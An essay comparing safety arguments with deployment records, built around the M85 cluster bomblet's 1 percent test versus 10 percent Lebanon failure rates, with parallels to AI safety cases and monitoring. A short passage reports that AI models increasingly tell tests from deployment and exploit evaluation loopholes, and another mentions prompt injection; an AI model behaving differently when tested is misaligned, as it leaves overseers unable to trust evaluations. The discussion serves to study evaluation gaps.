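# Judging AI risk: arguments that a system can be used safely, and the record of its use

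## Arguments that a product can be used safely, and records of what it did

In tests, about 1 percent of M85 bomblets, small explosive charges that an artillery shell scatters over a target, failed to explode. King, Dullum and Østern (2007) estimate in *M85* that about 10 percent failed in southern Lebanon, where Israel fired them during its 2006 war with Hezbollah.

Governments that wanted to keep the M85 relied on the test figure, and their critics came to rely on the field figure. Similar disputes arise over many risky products, and lately over AI systems such as driverless cars, hospital alarms, chatbots and software that selects targets in war. One side makes an in-principle safe-use argument, which is the claim that a regulator should permit a product because some way of using it keeps harm acceptably low. They support the claim with design, tests, rules of use or law. The other side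 cites the deployment record, which is what people know about the product's behaviour in real use, meaning the incidents, the failures and the amount of use in which they occurred. Makers also cite the record when it favours them. When the argument and the record conflict, a regulator must decide how much weight to give each.

### What a cluster munition is

A cluster munition is a weapon that releases many small bombs, known as submunitions or bomblets, over an area. It may be an aircraft bomb, a missile, a rocket or an artillery shell. Riordan's *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a legal note for the United Nations, uses an attack on an airstrip to explain the weapon's military appeal. A single large bomb leaves one crater, which the enemy can fill quickly, while a cluster attack may leave hundreds that take days to repair. Riordan adds that armies have seldom kept the weapon for such special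 jobs and have used it against every imaginable military target.

The shells that carried M85 bomblets into Lebanon held 49 each. The gun crew sets a time fuze in the nose of the shell to go off 400 to 600 metres above the ground. The fuze lights a powder charge, which pushes the bomblets out through the back of the shell, and the shell's spin helps spread them over a circle of up to 100 metres in radius. Each bomblet weighs about 300 grams and has a fuze that should set it off when it hits hard ground. A bomblet that does not explode as intended and stays on or under the ground is a dud, and the failure rate is the share of bomblets that become duds. The M85 also has a self-destruct mechanism, a backup fuze that should explode the bomblet if the main fuze fails.

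Duds can kill long after a war has ended. They often sink into soft ground or water and surface years or decades later, and children often pick them up, according to Chatham House's *Supplying Ukraine with cluster bombs sends the wrong message to the world* (2023). The article puts failure rates in recent conflicts at an estimated 10 to 40 percent, against much lower rates in testing. The M85 was the best bomblet of its type, yet it still had a large test-to-field gap, the difference between the failure rate measured in tests and the rate in real use. If the article's estimate is even roughly right, such a gap was not unusual.

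### The safe-use argument in four premises

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. A safe way of using the product exists.
2. Its actual users will use it that way.
3. The tests represent the conditions of use.
4. The harm that remains is tolerable.

Therefore a regulator should permit the product.

In public, a maker usually describes the safe use, gives a test result and leaves the other premises unstated. The conclusion still depends on every premise, so refuting any one of them defeats the argument. This does not show that the product is dangerous, only that the argument fails to justify permitting it.

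The easiest claim to establish is that a safe use exists. One successful demonstration is enough, or even a plausible description. Defenders of cluster munitions pointed out that the weapons are "not incapable of being used discriminately", as Riordan phrases it, for example against a military target with only combatants around. To refute such a claim, a critic would have to show that every possible use does too much harm, which is true of very few products. A UN group of experts set the same low standard in its conclusion on autonomous weapons, which rules out those "incapable of being used in compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law, the law of war). An article from Just Security, an online law journal, called this true but rather obvious.

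Watching people use a product is a better way to learn what they will do with it than examining the product. Usage logs, training records and trials with ordinary users can support the premise that people will use it safely, while patterns of misuse or error count against it. Riordan replies to the weapon's defenders that civilians are almost always present in modern conflicts, so its properties make indiscriminate use unusually likely, even if a careful commander could avoid it on an empty plain. Users can also make honest mistakes. King and colleagues list fuzes that the crew set wrongly among the reasons shells fail to open properly, and stress makes such errors more likely.

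The person who is supposed to check an AI system's output is often the weak point. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes "automation bias", the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny. A safety argument that depends on a doctor or an officer catching the system's mistakes needs evidence that they do catch them.

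Tests depart from the conditions of use partly because someone has to measure the result. Engineers need to find every dud, so Norway tested the M85 on flat, hard gravel. Norway also suspended its 2006 trials for a day because of strong wind, which King and colleagues explain was noisy enough to interfere with the microphones that recorded the explosions. Bomblets used in war are exposed to wind too. The best support for this premise would be a close match between test and field rates for similar products, and the next best would be separate tests under each important field condition. A wide gap between test and field rates refutes the premise directly.

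Unlike a bomblet, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A good test result may therefore not carry over to deployment. They use "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards.

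Whether the remaining harm is tolerable depends partly on its size, which is the failure rate times the amount of use times the harm each failure does, so a low failure rate can still leave a lot of harm if use is heavy. Perhaps four million bomblets of all types fell on South Lebanon in 2006, a figure that comes from Israeli media reports. King and colleagues calculate in *M85* (Norwegian People's Aid, 2007) that a failure rate of only 1 percent would still have left about 40,000 duds. A notice at the front of the 2025 reissue makes the same point with two versions of one missile, one carrying a single warhead and the other 950 bomblets. If 10 percent of both the warheads and the bomblets fail, 500 single-warhead missiles leave 50 duds and 500 cluster missiles leave 47,500.

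The remaining question, how many duds a village should have to live with, is a value judgement. Casualty counts, clearance costs and the likely harm from whatever weapon the army would use instead can inform that judgement but can't settle it.

The premises also depend on one another. King and colleagues cite Human Rights Watch's finding that the promise of a low failure rate "lulled" British forces in Iraq into taking less care with the M85. A reassuring test result can lead people to use a product less carefully than the safety argument assumed.

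### Why a record needs exposure

Exposure is the amount of use a product has had, measured in units such as bomblets fired, miles driven or patients monitored. Without it, a count of failures doesn't show how often the product fails. Suppose two makers sell hospitals small robots that carry medicines along corridors, and each maker's robots have had ten collisions with people. If maker A's robots have made 2,000 trips and maker B's have made 2 million, then A's have collided with someone once every 200 trips on average, and B's once every 200,000.

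Maker C's robots have had no collisions in 100 trips. If they were as bad as A's, with a 1 in 200 chance of a collision on each trip, the chance of completing 100 trips without one would be 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 61 percent. So a buyer should expect a record like C's even from robots as bad as A's. The chance of having no collisions would fall to 5 percent only after about 600 trips.

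Maker D also has no collisions on file in 2 million trips by its robots. But D's hospitals have no form for reporting collisions, and the robots keep no log of contacts, so the lack of recorded collisions doesn't show that there were none.

Real records can have both problems at once. Israel did not publish where it had fired its M85s or how many, so King and colleagues had to work out the exposure from traces at individual strike sites. They knew of those sites only because clearance teams had found unexploded bomblets there. A strike in which every bomblet exploded would have gone unnoticed, which pushes the estimated failure rate up.

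### What each kind of evidence can do

An argument can cover harms that have not happened yet. A new product has no record, and for some harms nobody should wait for one. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies acted on test results, with no attack on record. However, Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people open to serious harm.

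A record of use can reveal causes of failure that the safety argument left out. In 1999 Norway planted spruce trees on its testing ground to find out whether vegetation affected cluster munitions. The testers saw no bomblets caught in the branches and concluded that vegetation made no difference to the failure rate. But King and colleagues note that in Lebanon many bomblets caught in olive trees, which have very different foliage from spruce.

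Surprises of this kind are even more likely with AI. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that engineers train a model and then discover what it can do, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Some weaknesses appear only in use or in tests that closely resemble use. One example is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that somebody has planted in text it reads. Lee and colleagues also note that many AI products run on another company's model, which that company may change without notice. This limits the record, because last year's incident data may describe an earlier version of the system.

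The two kinds of evidence together often leave the question open, and the outcome then depends on rules about proof. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for a side to meet its burden. For example, if the law permits only corridor robots that collide less than once in 1,000 trips, Maker C's 100 trips without a collision cannot show whether its robots meet the limit. The robots are then kept out of use if C bears the burden of proof, and allowed to run if the regulator bears it.

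How much further evidence C would need depends on the standard. A strict law might require a run of collision-free trips so long that robots exactly at the limit would have only a 5 percent chance of completing it. That is about 3,000 trips. If the law accepts a 50 percent chance, the same robots would need only about 700.

### Safety cases and post-market monitoring

In some industries a maker has to argue in a written safety case that its product is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes safety cases as reports in which a developer argues step by step, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which it will run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Lee and colleagues divide a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments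 that connect them. The claim might be that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, the evidence might be test results, and the argument would explain why those tests bear on real attackers. A reviewer can then challenge the argument as well as the results, and assumptions about users and test conditions are harder to leave unstated. The known danger is "paper safety", engineers' term for a document that merely rubber-stamps a decision. Feakins and colleagues also object that safety cases for advanced AI mostly justify the decision to release a model and cover its design and the period after release too thinly. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout development, not because the test planes did not crash. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an "aspirational north star"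 and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power.

Post-market monitoring is the planned collection of performance and harm data after a product is in use. Some of the data may come from incident reporting, a duty or practice of reporting harm or near-harm to an authority or database. Somebody has to decide in advance what to count, including exposure. Britain fired M85s in Iraq in 2003, and people who worked there afterwards noticed more duds than the tests had suggested. Nobody recorded the duds systematically, so King and colleagues could draw no firm conclusion. A proper count might have exposed the gap between test and field results three years before Lebanon. Feakins and colleagues count continued evaluation after release among the most basic principles of safety engineering, and Lee and colleagues include field data among the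 evidence that should keep a safety case up to date. Monitoring assumes that the maker can see the product in use and can act on what it finds. Neither assumption holds reliably for AI models whose weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) are public. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall such models and that people can run them where nobody is monitoring, so a regulator has to rely much more on the argument made before release.

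## The M85 bomblet: about 1 percent failures in tests, about 10 percent in Lebanon

Israel Military Industries (IMI), a state-owned arms maker, developed the M85 because the American bomblets of the time failed so often. Those bomblets had a single fuze, with no backup if it failed on impact. IMI added a self-destruct mechanism, and several governments came to treat it as the solution to duds. By 2002 IMI had made more than 60 million M85s, according to a company figure cited in Human Rights Watch's *Israel and Cluster Munitions*.

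### How the bomblet arms, explodes and self-destructs

Before firing, the M85's detonator sits in a small metal slide, out of line with the main charge. The bomblet arms when the slide moves sideways and brings the detonator directly under the striker, a pin that hits the detonator on landing. Until then, a spring-loaded locking pin and the point of the striker, which sits in the slide, hold the slide in place.

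When the shell ejects its bomblets, they keep its fast spin, which throws each bomblet's locking pin outwards. A ribbon on top of the bomblet unfurls and drags against the air, which unscrews the striker and lifts its point clear of the slide. The spin then carries the freed slide across, and another pin stops it from moving back.

The slide's movement also lights the backup. A small hammer on the end of the slide swings round and lights a powder that burns for 15 seconds. The bomblet normally lands after eight to ten seconds. On impact the striker should drop onto the detonator, which sets off the main charge. If that doesn't happen, the burning powder should reach the detonator five to seven seconds later and set it off.

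King and colleagues point to two weaknesses in this design. The self-destruct powder starts to burn only when the slide moves, so a bomblet that fails to arm has no working backup. Both routes also end at the same detonator, so neither can work if it is faulty. They count at least 20 things that can go wrong before the bomblet is armed. Østern (2025) explains in *M85 study revisited* that at the ribbon stage alone, the clip may not release, or the ribbon may tangle, tear off or get knotted to another bomblet's ribbon.

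### What the buyers believed, and what the tests found

British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed that 0.74 percent of their M85 bomblets would fail. The figure came from acceptance trials, in which the army fires samples of new ammunition before taking it into service. In those trials, 22 of 2,940 bomblets from 60 shells failed, according to a defence ministry letter quoted by Human Rights Watch.

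But in April 2003 a defence minister told Parliament that the shell had a "proven maximum" bomblet failure rate of 2 percent, according to Hansard (2003), the official record of parliamentary proceedings. In June he added that the target was a reliability of at least 95 percent (Hansard, 2003), so a failure rate of 5 percent would still have met it.

Britain fired 102,802 M85s in Iraq. Knut Furunes, a Norwegian ordnance specialist who worked there afterwards, recalled finding two or three duds per shell and sometimes four, which would mean a failure rate of 4 to 8 percent. King and colleagues treat his recollection as anecdotal.

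In September 2005 British troops took 175 shells to Hjerkinn, a testing range in the Norwegian mountains, where 197 of the 8,575 bomblets (2.3 percent) failed. Norway's own stock of the same bomblet had a failure rate of 2.04 percent in another test. These results embarrassed the Norwegian government, which had announced in 2004 that it would accept no bomblet with a failure rate above 1 percent, whatever the climate or terrain. After the media reported the tests, the defence minister ordered new ones.

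The army held the tests in autumn 2006 and fired 192 shells at a field of sand and gravel, where acoustic and optical sensors recorded the time and place of every explosion. Of 9,408 bomblets, 104 became duds, a failure rate of 1.11 percent. The rate rose with the amount of propellant, from 0.92 percent with four modules (58 of 6,272 bomblets) to 1.47 percent with five (46 of 3,136). Norway had already suspended use of its cluster munitions and now extended the suspension.

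### Counting duds and shells in Lebanon

Without Israel's firing data, King and colleagues had to estimate both the number of duds and the number of bomblets from what lay on the ground. Clearance records listed 107 places where teams had found either M85s or a nearly identical Israeli bomblet without the backup. They confirmed 19 of these as M85 sites and studied six in detail. At four of the six, a specially trained team searched the whole surface and then the soil to a depth of 20 centimetres. The UN-backed mine action centre in South Lebanon assigned the sites for clearance and prioritised them by location, not by the number of duds.

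The count included duds that the Lebanese army had already destroyed, if the researchers could establish where each had lain. At one site, it also included a dud that had exploded and killed a goat.

To count the shells, the team looked for debris and craters. A shell's base falls off just before the bomblets come out, and the aluminium plate that pushes them out leaves the shell with them. The empty casing flies on past the bomblets and usually digs a distinct crater. Loose ribbons and small blast holes mark where bomblets exploded. The team used these traces to work out how many shells had opened over a site, then multiplied by 49, the number of bomblets in each shell.

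| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 804, near Aytaroun | at most 4 | at most 196 | at least 19 | at least 9.6% |
| 805, near Aytaroun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| 601 Alpha, Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The count of four shells at site 804 is uncertain, because one of the four base parts may have come from a shell that scattered its bomblets outside the site. With three shells, the failure rate there would be about 13 percent.

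At the other three sites the researchers could not establish the number of shells, so they calculated how many it would have taken to leave the duds they found. One site had at least 20 duds in a square 50 metres across. At a 1 percent failure rate, Israel would have had to fire about 40 shells into that square, and a strike that heavy would have left obvious traces.

### How far to trust the field figure

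The three measured rates rest on only eight shells, against 192 in the Norwegian test. King and colleagues acknowledge that relying on sites with known duds skews the sample. By a rough calculation, if the true failure rate were 1 percent, about 61 percent of shells would leave no duds and go unnoticed. The rest would leave an average of 1.26 duds each, an apparent failure rate of 2.6 percent. The eight shells in Lebanon left more than five duds each. For the measured rate to reach 10 percent, the sites would also have to be unusually bad, which is possible. At another M85 site the Mines Advisory Group, a British clearance charity, estimated a rate of only 1.5 to 3 percent after a brief visit, although it expected a full search to find more duds.

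The inferred number of shells is another weak point. Every shell the team missed would make the failure rate look higher than it was, and other people may have removed debris from some sites before the researchers came. But for the failure rate at site 805 to be only 1 percent, the team would have to have found three shells and missed about 32.

Some of the people behind the study also wanted it to find a high failure rate. Norwegian People's Aid, which published it and employed Østern, was campaigning for a ban. The editor, Richard Moyes, worked for Landmine Action, another campaigning group. The Norwegian foreign ministry paid for the work while Norway was leading the effort to negotiate a treaty. But King is a former British Army bomb disposal officer, and Dullum was chief scientist of a defence institute that advises the Norwegian armed forces, which owned M85s. The study gives the map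 coordinates of nearly all the sites and includes photographs of the bomblets, so sceptics could check some of its evidence. Human Rights Watch reports that the mine action centre also put the failure rate at 10 percent or more, but the centre had supplied data for the study, so it was not a fully independent source.

Two features of the study, however, lowered its failure rate. King and colleagues excluded every shell that opened too low or hit the ground unopened, because they wanted to measure only the bomblet's reliability. Three such shells at Bafliyah left 43 duds, and including them would raise the site's failure rate from 12.2 to 25 percent. All 49 duds at the site are a danger to anyone farming there. Conditions also favored the M85. The ground was mostly hard, the weather was good, and professional crews fired from their own territory without coming under return fire. Ten percent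 is a rough figure that could be several points too high or too low, but it is hard to see how counting errors could bring it down to 1 percent.

### Replies from Switzerland, Britain and the manufacturer

The Swiss army defended the M85 in 2007, before the study appeared. Colonel Prasenjit Chaudhuri said that only 2 percent of its bomblets failed to detonate on impact, according to Swissinfo's *Partial ban on cluster bombs draws fire*. Switzerland also claimed that technical changes made its version different from the one Israel used. King and colleagues answered that small design changes would not affect most of the causes of failure. Switzerland later joined the ban and by March 2019 had destroyed its stockpile of 12.2 million bomblets of all types, according to Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*.

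The British defence ministry was still defending "the UK variant" in the spring of 2008, after the study came out. In a statement reprinted in DefenceTalk's *Use of Cluster Bombs* (2008), the ministry said the weapon had been very effective against Iraqi armour and had saved British lives. The statement gives no failure rate and does not mention Lebanon. *Further memorandum from Head, Parliamentary Relations Team, Foreign and Commonwealth Office* (Cooke, 2008) explains that government policy at the time was to give up "dumb" cluster munitions, and that the M85 did not count as one "because of its self-destruct mechanism". The classification depended on the bomblet having this mechanism, whether or not it worked. Britain had withdrawn the M85 from service by the time Cooke wrote.

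IMI never answered the researchers, even when they asked for the correct name of the similar bomblet without a backup. In 2008 it still claimed a failure rate below 1 percent, and Ynetnews reported that Israel was switching from American bomblets to the M85 as a lesson of the war. Israeli officials blamed the duds in Lebanon mainly on American ammunition that was badly designed or too old. King and colleagues' findings partly support this, since the M85 failed much less often than the American types. But doing better than those bomblets does not show that the M85 met IMI's claimed failure rate. None of these replies included a different count from the field.

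### Why the two rates differ

The condition of the duds suggests what went wrong. In the 2006 test, 95 of the 104 duds had never armed (about 1 percent of all the bomblets), and the other nine had armed but not exploded (about 0.1 percent). In Lebanon, about half the duds from normally opened shells were fully armed. If the overall failure rate there was 10 percent, about 5 percent of the bomblets failed to arm and another 5 percent armed but did not explode. Failures to arm were then about five times as common as in the test, and failures after arming about fifty times as common.

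Fast spin probably explains some of the failures to arm. A larger propellant charge makes the shell leave the gun faster and spin faster. As the bomblets come out, the fuze of one can catch in the base of the next and bend, which jams the slide. Too much spin can also bend the small tab that holds the locking pin. In the Norwegian tests, failures increased when the shells spun at more than about 160 turns a second. Nobody outside the Israeli army knows what charges it used in Lebanon, but armies usually fire long-range shells of this kind with large charges. King and colleagues estimate that a large charge would give 185 to 195 turns a second. The Israeli bomblets may therefore have come out under more strain than any that Norway tested. The Norwegian results don't show how steeply failures rise at those speeds.

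Whether an armed bomblet explodes depends heavily on the ground it hits. Dullum (2008) explains in *Cluster weapons* that an impact fuze works well on firm, flat, bare ground, while grass, mud, sand and snow soften the impact, sometimes so much that the detonator does not fire. Some bomblets of the same general type as the M85 have failed more than half the time in snow. Norway's flat gravel was close to ideal. Lebanon had farmland and olive trees, but also a lot of stony soil, so soft landings alone can't easily account for a fiftyfold increase.

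Age may have contributed. The bomblets Israel fired dated from 1990 and were about 16 years old, while those in the Norwegian test were eight or nine. King and colleagues doubt that this made much difference, but they cite a warning from Leon Springer, a US Army fuze specialist, that slow-burning powder of the kind in the backup is notoriously sensitive to ageing. Backups that had deteriorated with age would leave armed duds like those that were common in Lebanon.

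Firing mistakes account for little of the measured gap. A tired crew can set the time fuze wrongly or misjudge the height of a hillside, so that the shell opens too low for the bomblets to arm. King and colleagues excluded such shells, so these mistakes add to the number of duds on the ground but hardly affect the 10 percent figure. Rough handling could still have damaged some of the bomblets the researchers counted.

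Averaging made the test results look a little better. Norway fired two thirds of its bomblets at the lower charge. With the proportions reversed, the same two failure rates would average 1.29 percent instead of 1.11. The British ministry combined its acceptance trials with the 2005 test at Hjerkinn, which turned rates of 0.74 and 2.3 percent into an average of 1.9. In an April 2007 answer reprinted in Battle Updates, a minister gave an average of about 2 percent for all test and acceptance firings. Such an average may be accurate but is little help to a commander in predicting failures in the next barrage, which will use one charge on one kind of ground.

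The 1 percent failure rate in tests may need more explanation than the 10 percent rate in Lebanon. Dullum collected failure rates for ordinary ammunition from five decades of Norwegian firing reports. About 5 percent of high-explosive artillery shells and mortar bombs failed, as did 20 percent of one type of 20-millimetre round. Most of this ammunition has better and more expensive fuzes than bomblets do, and Dullum concluded that a bomblet failure rate above 10 percent should not be surprising.

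### A backup that the test hardly used

On hard ground, the main fuze works so well that the self-destruct mechanism is rarely needed. Of the 9,304 bomblets that exploded in the 2006 test, only 26 were set off by the self-destruct mechanism. Another nine armed but did not explode because both the main fuze and the self-destruct mechanism failed. So only 35 self-destruct mechanisms were needed, and nine of them, about a quarter, did not work. Without the mechanism, the overall failure rate would have been 1.38 percent instead of 1.11, so the feature that was supposed to distinguish the M85 made little difference to its test result.

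On soft ground the backup would matter much more. The following figures are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that 10,000 bomblets fall on ground soft enough to make the main fuze fail 20 percent of the time:

- About 1 percent never arm, as in the test. That leaves 100 duds and 9,900 armed bomblets.
- The main fuze fails in 20 percent of the armed bomblets, which is 1,980.
- The backup fails in 9 out of 35 of those, which leaves about 510 more duds.

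The total would be about 610 duds, or roughly 6 percent. That is more than five times the bomblet's 1.11 percent failure rate on gravel, with no change in the quality of any part.

But 35 cases are too few to measure the backup's failure rate precisely. With nine failures, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 43 percent, which would put the overall failure rate between about 3.5 and 9.6 percent. Earlier Norwegian tests had found that the backup worked 70 to 80 percent of the time, which is consistent with that range. The manufacturer's trials had suggested 97 percent, according to the British letter quoted by Human Rights Watch, and with that figure the overall failure rate would be only 1.6 percent. The safety of the M85 on soft ground therefore depends heavily on the backup's reliability, which the largest Norwegian test measured only roughly.

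The illustration also assumes that the backup fails as often on mud as on gravel, which may be too pessimistic. A main fuze that fails on hard ground probably has a bad detonator, which disables the backup too. More of the failures on mud would come from soft landings, which leave a working detonator that the backup's powder can still set off.

### What a large sample can and cannot show

A low failure rate takes a lot of testing to establish. King and colleagues give a table of how many bomblets a tester has to drop to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below some limit. The answer depends on how many fail along the way:

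| Limit to show | No failures | 1 failure | 2 failures | 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 7,752 |
| 0.06% | 4,992 | 7,905 | 10,491 | 12,921 |

The 299 comes from the same kind of calculation as the hospital robot figure. If 1 percent of bomblets fail, the chance that *n* in a row work is 0.99 to the power of *n*, which first drops below 5 percent when *n* is 299. So if 299 bomblets all explode, either the failure rate is below 1 percent or the tester has had luck that would occur less than one time in twenty. Each failure makes the result easier to explain by luck, so the tester needs more bomblets to rule luck out.

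The British acceptance trials found a failure rate of 0.74 percent, but this did not show, at the usual level of confidence, that the true rate was below 1 percent. If the true rate were 1 percent, a batch of 2,940 bomblets would still produce 22 or fewer duds about one time in ten. The Norwegian test of 2006 fell far short. A sample of 10,000 can contain at most 83 duds to support a claim of less than 1 percent, and Norway found 104 in a slightly smaller sample.

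The 49 bomblets in a shell share a charge, a spin rate and a landing area, so testing 9,408 bomblets from 192 shells provides less evidence than 9,408 independent trials would. The calculation nevertheless treats each bomblet as a separate trial under the same conditions.

The table also doesn't account for the difference between gravel and an olive grove. Dropping another 100,000 bomblets at Hjerkinn would give a very precise failure rate for that site, but it would not narrow the range of possible rates in mud at all, because none of the bomblets would have landed in mud. Failure rates can differ even at the same site. British bomblets failed at a rate of 2.3 percent at Hjerkinn in 2005, and Norwegian ones at 1.11 percent a year later. With samples of that size, the difference is far too large to put down to chance.

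To learn how often bomblets fail on soft ground, testers have to test them there, even if that means using fewer bomblets. Finding the duds in mud or deep snow and digging them out is slow and dangerous. King and colleagues doubt that an army could ever test in the full range of conditions in which it might fight.

### Counting only the "hazardous" duds

Some governments and manufacturers preferred to count a dud as hazardous only if it had armed, which made the numbers much smaller. Norwegian People's Aid's *"Dangerous dud rate" is misleading* gives the example of an army that tests 5,000 bomblets and gets 350 duds, a failure rate of 7 percent. Only 35 of the duds are armed, so the "hazardous dud rate" is 0.7 percent. The bomblet passes a 1 percent limit on that rate, although the other 315 duds are also lying on the ground. Germany proposed a limit of this kind before 2008.

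Colonel Chaudhuri's defence of the Swiss M85 used the same method. Having said that 2 percent of the bomblets failed, he told Swissinfo that only one dud in 20 was dangerous, and so only one bomblet in a thousand. In a 2007 letter to an Australian Senate inquiry, IMI claimed a hazardous dud rate of 0.06 percent and compared it with rates of 20 to 40 percent for American bomblets. The American rates counted all duds, armed or not, so the comparison was meaningless. The hazardous dud rate was also higher than IMI claimed. It was about 0.1 percent in Norway, where 9 of 9,408 bomblets were armed duds, and around 5 percent in Lebanon.

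The measure is hard to defend because unarmed duds can still explode. They are generally less sensitive than armed ones, as Dullum says, but handling can finish arming them. The Norwegian defence institute expected to prove them safe when it tested unarmed duds from the 2006 firings. It put them in cement mixers for up to 30 minutes to imitate rough handling and transport, and 18 of 93 M85s exploded, as did 14 of 40 bomblets of another type. Dropping the duds 12 metres onto a steel floor set off only 2.4 percent of the M85s. In another experiment, a single light hammer blow sometimes armed a dummy bomblet that contained no explosive.

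Half an hour in a cement mixer is harsh treatment, so these results don't show how likely a dud is to explode when a child picks it up. But they do rule out treating unarmed duds as harmless. A fair measure of danger would give an unarmed dud less weight than an armed one, but setting that weight requires knowing how people handle the duds they find.

### The 2025 reissue and newer designs

Norwegian People's Aid reissued the study in September 2025, 17 years after the study had informed negotiations on the treaty banning cluster munitions. Lithuania had just become the first country to leave the treaty. In its notice of withdrawal, Lithuania cited "significant advancements" in the technology, including better self-destruct features.

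The publisher rejects this in a notice at the front of the reissued study by King and colleagues. It acknowledges that some new bomblets with new self-destruct mechanisms have appeared since 2008, notably in Russia, but maintains that none on the market or in development meaningfully changes the study's conclusions. Norwegian People's Aid's *Record clearance of cluster munitions achieved* (2025) repeats the point and adds that complex self-destruct mechanisms bring new risks. Østern argues that better engineering can reduce the number of duds but never to an acceptable level, because bomblets have to be small and tightly packed, which limits how reliable a fuze can be.

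That argument is plausible, but it is a prediction about designs other than the M85. Some engineers had already tried to overcome the M85's main weakness. Dullum described an American bomblet, the M80, with a battery meant to fire the detonator even if the bomblet had failed to arm, so that any remaining dud would be fairly safe to handle. He thought such designs had promise if engineers could make the battery cheap, reliable and able to survive years in storage. The passage Østern quotes from Lithuania's notice gives no failure rate for the improved munitions, and the publisher dismisses the newer designs in its notice without giving a field count for them.

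## How the cluster munition negotiations moved the burden of proof

In April 2003, while British troops were fighting in Iraq, defence secretary Geoff Hoon told the House of Commons that using any weapon means balancing the risk to civilians against the protection of one's own forces. He said of cluster bombs, "I am confident that the right balance has been struck." In July an MP asked what reviews the Ministry of Defence had carried out of civilian casualties from unexploded bomblets in the Gulf, Kosovo and Afghanistan. Adam Ingram, the armed forces minister, answered that it had carried out none.

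*Out of Balance* (Rappert, 2005), a study of what the government knew, opens by quoting both answers. Rappert searched the official record of Parliament from 1990 to 2005 for every mention of cluster bombs, munitions or weapons, and sorted the more than 900 entries by theme. The campaigning group Landmine Action, which published the study, was already calling for a moratorium on the weapons, but most of the evidence comes from ministers' own statements to Parliament.

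### What British ministers knew

In September 2003 a defence minister said that the government had "no means of knowing" how many unexploded cluster bombs lay in Iraq or how many people they had killed since the war. But by May 2004 clearance teams had removed about 930,000 items of unexploded ordnance from the British-led sector, including about 5,800 bomblets. The ministry had no breakdown of these by type or country of origin. If all 5,800 came from the 102,802 M85s that Britain had fired, at least 5.6 percent of those had failed. If most came from other weapons, the rate could have been far lower. Sorting the bomblets by type would have helped establish the M85's failure rate. Rappert cites an army letter about forthcoming rules that told disposal teams to identify each item by specific type where they could.

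Ministers had no casualty figures of their own but were sceptical of other people's. In the summer of 2003 they said they had received "no proven reports" of civilian casualties from cluster munitions in Iraq, and Hoon called press accounts unsubstantiated. Iraq Body Count, a group that tallies civilian deaths, had by then estimated that American and British cluster munitions had killed at least 200 civilians and possibly 372. Duds accounted for 147 of the 372. For Kosovo, one minister passed on a NATO count of 22 civilians killed and 27 injured by bomblets. Another later gave Parliament the UN mine action centre's figures of 54 people killed and 106 injured.

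British ministers were less demanding about evidence of reliability than about evidence of casualties. For years they said that about 5 percent of the bomblets in the BL755, Britain's main air-dropped cluster bomb, failed to explode. In 2000, one minister told Parliament that Britain had dropped 106 or 107 of these bombs in the Falklands in 1982 and that clearance teams had found 1,492 unexploded bomblets. Each bomb held 147, so at least 9.5 percent had failed. The next year another minister again gave the figure as 5 percent. In 2005 the government told a meeting in Geneva that an updated version of the bomb had an "unacceptably high" failure rate, but kept it in service without explaining what had changed. Rappert complains that the government asked for strong proof of casualties while largely trusting manufacturers' claims of reliability.

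The government had a case. Ingram argued in 2004 that without cluster bombs British forces would need many more single-warhead bombs or shells to cover the same area. That would mean more explosive and more chances for one to miss its target, which might put civilians in more danger during the attack. Hoon added that Parliament would rightly criticise him if he put troops at risk by withholding an effective weapon. Casualty data was also hard to collect, because army doctors often could not tell which weapon had caused a shrapnel wound and never saw people treated elsewhere. For planned attacks, a board that included military officers and lawyers reviewed each target.

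Cluster munitions should be compared with the weapons that would replace them, but ministers offered no data for the comparison. Hoon suggested that the heavier replacement bombs might fail too, with worse consequences. Rappert answers that people have fewer accidents with large unexploded bombs than with small ones, citing data from Laos and elsewhere. The review board did not cover every attack, since pilots in Kosovo chose the weapon themselves when they attacked forces in the field. Ingram told Parliament in 2002 that the ministry did not consider ground conditions when choosing weapons, and he acknowledged the next year that those conditions affected failure rates. Rappert saw only public statements, so unpublished analyses may exist, though ministers under repeated questioning had every reason to mention them.

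### Why existing law favoured the user

A government could take this position because of how the law of war treats weapons. It bans a weapon outright if it causes unnecessary suffering, if it does widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment, or if by its nature it strikes soldiers and civilians without distinction. Riordan explains that only the last of these was a serious charge against cluster munitions. Defenders could answer it by pointing to a single lawful use.

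After that, the weapon's use is judged one attack at a time. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, agreed in 1977, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A critic therefore has to show that the harm the commander could foresee from a particular strike was out of proportion to what the commander hoped to gain, and the attacking army holds most of the information needed to show this.

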